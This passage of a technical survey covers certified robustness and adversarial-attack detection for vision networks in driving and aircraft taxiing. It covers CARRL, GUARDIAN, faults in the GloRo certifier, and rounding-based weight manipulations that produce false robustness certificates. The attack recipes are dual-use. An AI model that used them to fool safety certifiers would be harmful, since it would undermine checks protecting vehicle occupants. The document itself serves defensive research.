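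Dean and colleagues estimate S in their experiments from the steepest change found in dense samples around each training position. They prove how much to add for the gaps between samples, but the proof assumes a known Lipschitz constant for the error. They also point out that perception errors won't follow a normal distribution, which is a problem for residual tests that assume one when setting thresholds.

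The experiments tested the controllers on synthetic images of a moving circle and on dashboard images from CARLA, a driving simulator. One perception system was a convolutional network trained on about 30,000 images, and another matched visual features against 200 stored images. Over 200 runs, the robust controllers stayed close to the training data, while standard controllers drifted away until perception and control failed. The experiments did not include altered images or alarms.

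*Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022) also lets the perception error depend on the state. It estimates the error with Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, and trains a controller together with a certificate that accounts for this uncertainty. The certificate's reliability is limited by the reliability of those estimates.

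### Choosing the action with the best worst case

A system that rejects a sensor reading must still decide what to do next. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a warning about a fragile decision is of little use to a robot that must act at every step. Their method, CARRL, chooses an action that remains acceptable for every state the reading could represent.

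It works with a deep Q-network, which estimates the total future reward of each available action. An ordinary policy picks the action with the highest value. CARRL instead

1. takes every state within the perturbation budget of the reading,
2. computes a certified lower bound on each action's value over all those states, by replacing each ReLU with straight-line limits, and
3. picks the action with the highest lower bound.

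The budget can differ between inputs, since a reading in metres and one in degrees need different limits.

For example, suppose the car reads an obstacle's position and has two choices:

| Action | Value at the reading | Certified lower bound | Certified upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10 | −5 | 12 |
| Slow down | 7 | 4 | 8 |

An ordinary policy continues, while CARRL slows down. CARRL also certifies a limit on how much worse slowing down can be than the best action. No action can be worth more than 12 in the true state, and slowing down is worth at least 4, so the difference is at most 8.

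A single global Lipschitz bound would not change the decision, because it would lower both values by the same L · ε and "continue" would still have the higher value. The method depends on one action being more sensitive than another, so it needs a separate bound for each action, valid near the current reading.

The guarantee assumes that the Q-network's values are correct. Those values also assume that the robot will act on accurate sensor readings in the future, so the guarantee doesn't account for an attacker who keeps altering the readings. In simulations of a vehicle avoiding pedestrians and of a cart balancing a pole, CARRL recovered much of the performance lost to attacks and sensor noise.

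### Certified perception bounds on a taxiing aircraft

Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, account for later steps and allow any steering angle within the limits. Their system computes certified limits on a perception network's output while the aircraft is moving and overrides the controller when necessary:

1. Compute the lowest and highest output the network could give for any image within ε of the one it received.
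2. Widen this range by the network's largest normal error. The result is a box that must contain the aircraft's true state.
3. Check whether the planned steering command would keep the aircraft safe from every state in the box, despite the worst disturbance.
4. If it would, apply the command. Otherwise, replace it with the command that has the best worst case.

Step 3 uses a precomputed table of the states from which the aircraft can stay on the runway despite any disturbance.

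Rober and colleagues tested GUARDIAN on a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second on a runway 20 metres wide. A neural network estimated the aircraft's position and heading from images of 8 by 16 pixels. An attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.021 steered the unprotected aircraft off the runway, but the aircraft stayed on the runway when GUARDIAN was used.

For about three metres of travel, the box of possible positions extended beyond the runway's edge. The filter responded with a full turn to the right, which was safe from every position the aircraft could actually have occupied. Rober and colleagues simulated 100,000 trajectories consistent with the altered images, and all stayed on the runway. The calculations took 0.032 seconds per step on a desktop processor, well within the 0.1 seconds between steps.

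In a second test, a simulated vehicle located itself by its distances from four landmarks. The attack caused larger errors when most of the landmarks lay along one diagonal. GUARDIAN's boxes grew in the same places, so it intervened earlier there. GUARDIAN kept all twenty trajectories safe in each layout, while a filter that treated the estimated position as exact did not.

The proof requires a single steering direction that is safe for every dangerous state in the box. If the box reached both edges of the runway, turning right would help at one edge and cause an accident at the other. A loose bound can therefore invalidate the guarantee as well as make the filter too cautious. The table in step 3 also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. An image of 128 pixels is tiny, and the 32 by 32 colour image from the sign classifier has 24 times as many values.

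GUARDIAN doesn't raise an attack alarm. It treats clean and altered images alike, computing a box around each and steering away from the edge. An engineer could add an alarm by predicting where the previous box should have moved and checking whether it overlaps the new one. If the boxes didn't overlap, either the attacker exceeded the budget or an assumption about the aircraft is wrong. An attack within the budget would never trigger this alarm, because both boxes would contain the true state.

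A brief search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no driving, taxiing or drone experiment that combined certified perception bounds with an attack alarm. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) also studies a taxiing aircraft, but its perception guarantees are statistical. They come from a set of calibration images and hold with a chosen probability for similar images, so they may not hold for images supplied by an attacker.

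*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tests monitors for vision-based landing under blur, fog and changes in brightness. Under the strongest brightness change, a monitor that detects unfamiliar images reduced the remaining hazard from 0.605 to zero but lowered availability by 0.395. Since 0.605 and 0.395 add up to 1, this suggests that the monitor rejected every image. Under one level of frosted blur, it reduced the hazard only from 0.386 to 0.327.

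## Software checks and practice: rounding errors, false alarms and certification rules

A certified detector's proof covers the running program only if the code computes what the theorem describes. A bug, an algorithm that stops early or a rounding error in a sum can make the computed Lipschitz bound smaller than the true constant without warning. The detector may then accept attacks that it must reject under the theorem.

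### Faults in a published certifier

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined the code that Leino and colleagues released for GloRo networks and found three ways to make it certify fragile outputs, although the theorem behind the code was correct.

One fault affected the layers' spectral norms, which the code finds by the power method, rescaling a vector to length 1 after each multiplication. To avoid dividing by zero, the code added 10⁻⁹ to the vector's length before dividing. This makes no practical difference for ordinary weights, but in a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵, the vector's length after the multiplication is 10⁻¹⁰, a tenth of the number added to it. The vector therefore shrank with every repetition, and the code returned a norm almost 6% below the true one.

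To exploit this fault, Tobler and colleagues took an MNIST classifier with no robust training. They repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last, which leaves the product of the layers' norms unchanged. The code then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 budget of 1.58, but they found adversarial inputs within that budget for 8,682 of the certified images. Anyone who downloaded such a network and checked it with the published code would have thought it extremely robust.

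The second fault was in the rejection score, which is the highest score that a rival class could reach. The code should have left out only the winning class, but it left out every class whose score equalled the winner's. If all the scores were equal, no rivals remained, and the code certified the input at every budget. Such an input lies exactly on a class boundary, so even a tiny change could alter its class. An attacker who knows the weights can find one by searching for an input that makes every score zero. This attack worked on networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

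The third fault came from rounding. When weights were near 10⁻³⁸, about the smallest size float32 can store at full precision, the code computed a Lipschitz constant of zero and then certified every input at every budget.

### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer states what the code must guarantee, and the verifier checks that this holds for every possible input. Here the guarantee is that if the program certifies an output at budget ε, no ℓ2 perturbation of up to ε can change the label of any input that produces that output.

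The program computes a Lipschitz bound on the gap between each pair of class scores once per network, using the last layer's weights as Tsuzuku and colleagues do. It then checks each output by comparing its score gaps with these bounds multiplied by ε.

The power method approaches a layer's norm from below, so the program uses Gram iteration, which approaches it from above. Gram iteration replaces a matrix M with MᵀM, which squares its spectral norm, and repeats this n times. It then computes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. Taking the square root n times undoes the squaring and gives an upper bound for the original matrix. For the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), whose spectral norm is exactly 2, the two methods give:

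| Repetitions | Power method, starting from (1, 1) | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

Stopping early makes the Gram bound looser but never invalid. The program works with exact fractions. To keep them short, it truncates the matrix entries to 16 decimal places, then increases the bound by an upper limit on the resulting error.

The proof assumes a few standard facts of linear algebra, including the two that Gram iteration relies on. It covers only dense ReLU networks, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer, and only those without biases (added constants). It doesn't cover convolutional networks.

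Correcting the faults reduced certified accuracy very little. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons, the verified program certified 95.74% of the test images at a budget of 0.3, and the GloRo code certified 95.76%. A detector that rejected every uncertified image would have a false positive rate of 4.26%. Attacks changed the label of about 2.5% of the images, so more than half of those rejections were unavoidable. The certified accuracy was 95.40%.

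The results on CIFAR-10 were much weaker. At a budget of 0.141 (36/255), certified accuracy was 35.95%, compared with 73.2% for LipNeXt. Most of the difference comes from the dense network, which labelled only 57.7% of clean images correctly. Computing the bounds took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network. After that, each output took about 8 milliseconds to check.

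### Rounding inside the network

The Dafny proof assumes the network calculates with exact real numbers. In practice, networks use floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a fixed number of significant digits. A float32 operation normally has a relative error of at most 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. For float16, the limit is 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, which is 8,192 times as large.

A network that rounds is no longer a Lipschitz function, because two inputs on opposite sides of a rounding step can give outputs that differ by a fixed amount, however close the inputs are. This might not matter, because a certified Lipschitz bound usually overestimates the true constant by far more than any rounding error. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested whether it matters on the three networks from the Dafny study.

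Murray first searched for pairs of inputs that contradicted a certificate. Starting from a test image, the search crossed a class boundary and then moved back towards the image in ever smaller steps. It found such pairs for all three networks, and he stopped after 30 for each. In float32, the two inputs were about 0.00000004 to 0.000002 apart. In float16, they were 0.0004 to 0.009 apart, and the largest distance was about 6% of the CIFAR-10 budget.

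He then tested whether a certified test image could have a false certificate at the normal budget, with every pixel value restricted to the usual 256 levels. He attacked every certified image and found no such case for these networks. This doesn't prove that none exists, but it suggests that rounding is a minor concern for a network trained in the normal way and run in float32.

An attacker who can alter the weights can use rounding errors to produce false certificates. Murray added one million to every neuron in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic these changes almost cancel and leave the Lipschitz bounds unchanged. But float32 numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding errors in the output layer become large compared with the gaps between class scores. The altered network still labelled 98.33% of test images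 correctly, and the exact-arithmetic certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000. For 24 of those, Murray showed the certificate was false by finding another ordinary image within the budget that the network labelled differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates for Fashion-MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of the certified CIFAR-10 images.

Murray cites work by Szász and colleagues, who gave a network hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular numerical precision or order of addition. A certificate computed for one machine may therefore not hold when the network runs on another.

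### The corrected condition

Murray's solution keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and adds a separate allowance for rounding. For every rival class, the certifier requires

computed margin − L · ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0,

where L is a Lipschitz bound for the gap between the two scores. E₁ limits the rounding error in that gap at the input itself, and E₂ limits it at every other input within the budget. The proof goes from the received input z to any other input z′ within ε:

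1. The exact margin at z is at most E₁ below the computed one.
2. Moving from z to z′ lowers the exact margin by at most L · ε.
3. The computed margin at z′ is at most E₂ below the exact one.

Suppose "stop" leads "give way" by 3, the gap has a Lipschitz bound of 10 and the budget is 0.2. An attack can reduce the lead by at most 2, which leaves at least 1. The certificate holds if E₁ and E₂ are 0.1 and 0.2, since they total 0.3, but the detector has to reject the image if they are 0.5 and 0.6, since they total 1.1.

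The argument for certified detectors also applies here. If the detector accepts z under this condition, the network gives every input within ε of z the same label as z, even with rounding, and the clean original is one of those inputs.

The certifier computes the allowances layer by layer. Each layer can multiply the error it receives by up to roughly its spectral norm, and it adds new rounding errors that grow with the size of its input. The certifier also checks that no number becomes too large for the format to store.

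Murray's method certified nothing in float16 on any network, because a layer with n inputs adds up n products and the limit on rounding error grows with each one. The relative limit is (1 + u)ⁿ − 1, where u is the format's rounding error. For the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, this is about 0.0002 in float32 but 3.5 in float16, so the possible error is larger than the quantity being calculated. Actual errors are usually far smaller than this worst-case limit. Some processors multiply in float16 but add in float32, which Murray suggests modelling in future work.

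The table gives the share of clean inputs certified under exact arithmetic and under float32. EMNIST contains handwritten characters, here in 62 classes, and HIGGS contains measurements from particle physics. The results in the last column use a second run of the network in float64, a more precise format, to measure some of the rounding error instead of assuming the worst case.

| Data set | ε (ℓ2) | Exact arithmetic | Float32, worst case | Float32, with measurement |
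|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

On CIFAR-10, the average allowance for rounding was slightly larger than the average allowance for the attack. The rounding allowance grows with the image's ℓ2 norm, while the attack allowance depends only on the budget. A typical CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 norm of about 29, which is 207 times the budget, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. The network's design was not responsible, because the EMNIST network had the same hidden layers and lost little to rounding. The rounding allowance would be even larger for larger camera images. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so at the same brightness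 its ℓ2 norm is about seven times as large.

The new certifier rejected every counterexample from the earlier searches and certified nothing on the networks with altered weights. Murray also cut the computation for the CIFAR-10 network from 19 hours to 19.5 seconds by running the Gram iteration in float64 and tracking its rounding errors. Checking an input then took 2 to 8 milliseconds on a laptop, or up to 16 with the measurement. Murray intended the measurement for tests before deployment, but the proof doesn't depend on when the measurement is made, so a detector with enough time could use it on every frame.

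Murray checked his theorems with the Rocq proof assistant, but the certifier is an unverified Python program. He says he used generative AI throughout the work, including for the proofs and the code, and audited the definitions and theorem statements himself. On the three networks from the Dafny study, the program's exact-arithmetic results matched those of the verified certifier. The theory assumes standard rounding, which some software and graphics processors don't use.

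### False alarms at 30 frames a second

When a camera records 30 frames a second, even a small false positive rate causes frequent interruptions. At 10%, the detector rejects three clean frames every second. At 0.1%, it rejects 108 an hour, or about one every 33 seconds if the errors are independent.

Murray's float32 results allow the same calculation for a certified detector. At 30 images a second, the MNIST network would reject 4.5% of clean images, or more than one a second, and the CIFAR-10 network would reject 81.1%, or about 24 a second.

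To reach one false alarm an hour, the false positive rate has to be below 1 in 108,000. The usual test sets are too small to show this. If a detector raised no false alarms on 10,000 clean images, an engineer could conclude with 95% confidence only that its rate was below about 0.03%, which still allows a false alarm every 111 seconds. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 108,000 would take about 324,000 independent clean images with no false alarms.

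Three hours of video contain 324,000 frames, but they aren't independent. A dirty sign at dusk may stay in view for two seconds and appear in 60 similar frames, and a detector that rejects one of them will probably reject most of the others. A false positive rate of 0.1% could then mean a two-second gap every 33 minutes instead of a single lost frame every 33 seconds. A car travelling at 25 metres per second covers 50 metres during that gap.

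This also makes it less effective to wait for several rejections in a row, a common way to suppress false alarms. Requiring three would reduce a false alarm rate of 10% to 0.1% if errors were independent, but when frames are nearly identical, three rejections in a row may be almost as common as one. Engineers therefore need to measure how long runs of rejections last on recorded drives, as well as the share of frames rejected.

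### What the fallback has to do

When the detector rejects one or two frames in a row, the car can keep the last accepted label, since at 25 metres per second it moves less than a metre between frames. After a longer gap, it has to slow down because it may have missed a sign.

The fallback also needs information that the attack hasn't corrupted. A second classifier that reads the same camera image is a poor choice, because adversarial images often fool separately trained networks too. A map of known signs or a different kind of sensor would be safer.

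Alternating between two steering controllers can destabilise a car that either one alone would keep stable. Separate stability proofs for the main controller and the fallback are therefore not enough if the detector switches between them several times a second.

An attacker who can't change a label may still want the detector to reject frames, since this can block a road if every rejection stops the car. The certified radius also limits this attack. With a global Lipschitz bound L, a perturbation of size ε lowers the margin by at most √2 · L · ε, and so lowers the certified radius by at most ε. A clean image with a radius above 2ε therefore still has a radius above ε after the attack, and the detector accepts it with the same label.

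LipNeXt with extra training data had a certified accuracy of 81.7% at 36/255 and 68.6% at twice that distance. With a budget of 36/255, an attacker can neither change the label nor force a rejection on at least 68.6% of clean images. The detector normally accepts another 13.1% with the right label, but an attacker may be able to make it reject them.

### Standards, aviation and the AI Act

ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), is a voluntary international standard that describes how to select and apply formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets a requirement. According to the standard, statistics can demonstrate that a system keeps performing under varying conditions, but proving it requires formal analysis. The engineer describes the network's possible behaviour precisely, states the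 requirement mathematically, and then runs a tool that returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. A Lipschitz-based detector gives only two of these results. It accepts an image when it has a proof that the label is stable, and a rejection is inconclusive because the label may be stable anyway.

The standard defines stability as the extent to which the output stays the same when the input changes, and sensitivity as the extent to which it varies. A Lipschitz bound is direct evidence of stability. But a network also has to respond to meaningful changes in the image, and a low bound can prevent that, as it did for the smoothest Pong policies. (A note in the published text says that a more sensitive network is less likely to respond to informative changes, which contradicts the definition above it. The 2022 draft of the ISO/IEC standard stated this correctly.) The standard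 also covers deployment and monitoring, including changes in robustness during operation.

The most relevant work in aviation is *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)* (2023), from a joint project by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace. It examines how formal methods could help show that a learned component is robust. EASA describes the aim as meeting its objectives for the stability of both the learning algorithm and the trained model. The test case was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of equipment. The network outputs a number, so, as with the steering controller, the rejection rule for classifiers doesn't apply.

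EASA and Collins Aerospace concluded that the tools need further development before they can handle larger models, especially those with high-dimensional inputs. This applies strongly to perception, because camera images are among the highest-dimensional inputs a vehicle has. A later EASA project looked at three other aviation uses: transcribing air traffic control messages, avoiding collisions between drones, and inspecting aircraft from images. EASA says the project's findings will support its work on rules for AI.

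The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring detection. For high-risk systems, Article 15 calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks, including adversarial examples. Prevention and detection are separate items on that list. A certified Lipschitz bound could support a claim that small perturbations can't change an output, but a provider who claims to detect attacks needs evidence about the detector, including its false positive rate. The article doesn't prescribe a method, a perturbation budget or a maximum false positive rate, so the provider has to justify its choice of all three.

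### Evidence from systems in use

The experiments on certified Lipschitz detectors used stored test images. GUARDIAN steered only a simulated aircraft. Cheng's monitor ran on a physical race track but wasn't built to detect attacks.

An engineer therefore can't learn from these studies how often a certified detector would interrupt a real journey, how long the interruptions would last or whether a fallback would handle them. This gap doesn't show that such detectors fail in use. Companies may test or deploy safety software without publishing the results.

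There is evidence of two narrower failures. The released GloRo code certified thousands of fragile images, and Murray's float32 certifier would reject most clean CIFAR-10 images. A software change fixed the first problem with almost no loss of certified accuracy. The second depends on the network, the image size and the budget, so a trial on recorded driving could measure it before anyone relied on the detector in traffic.
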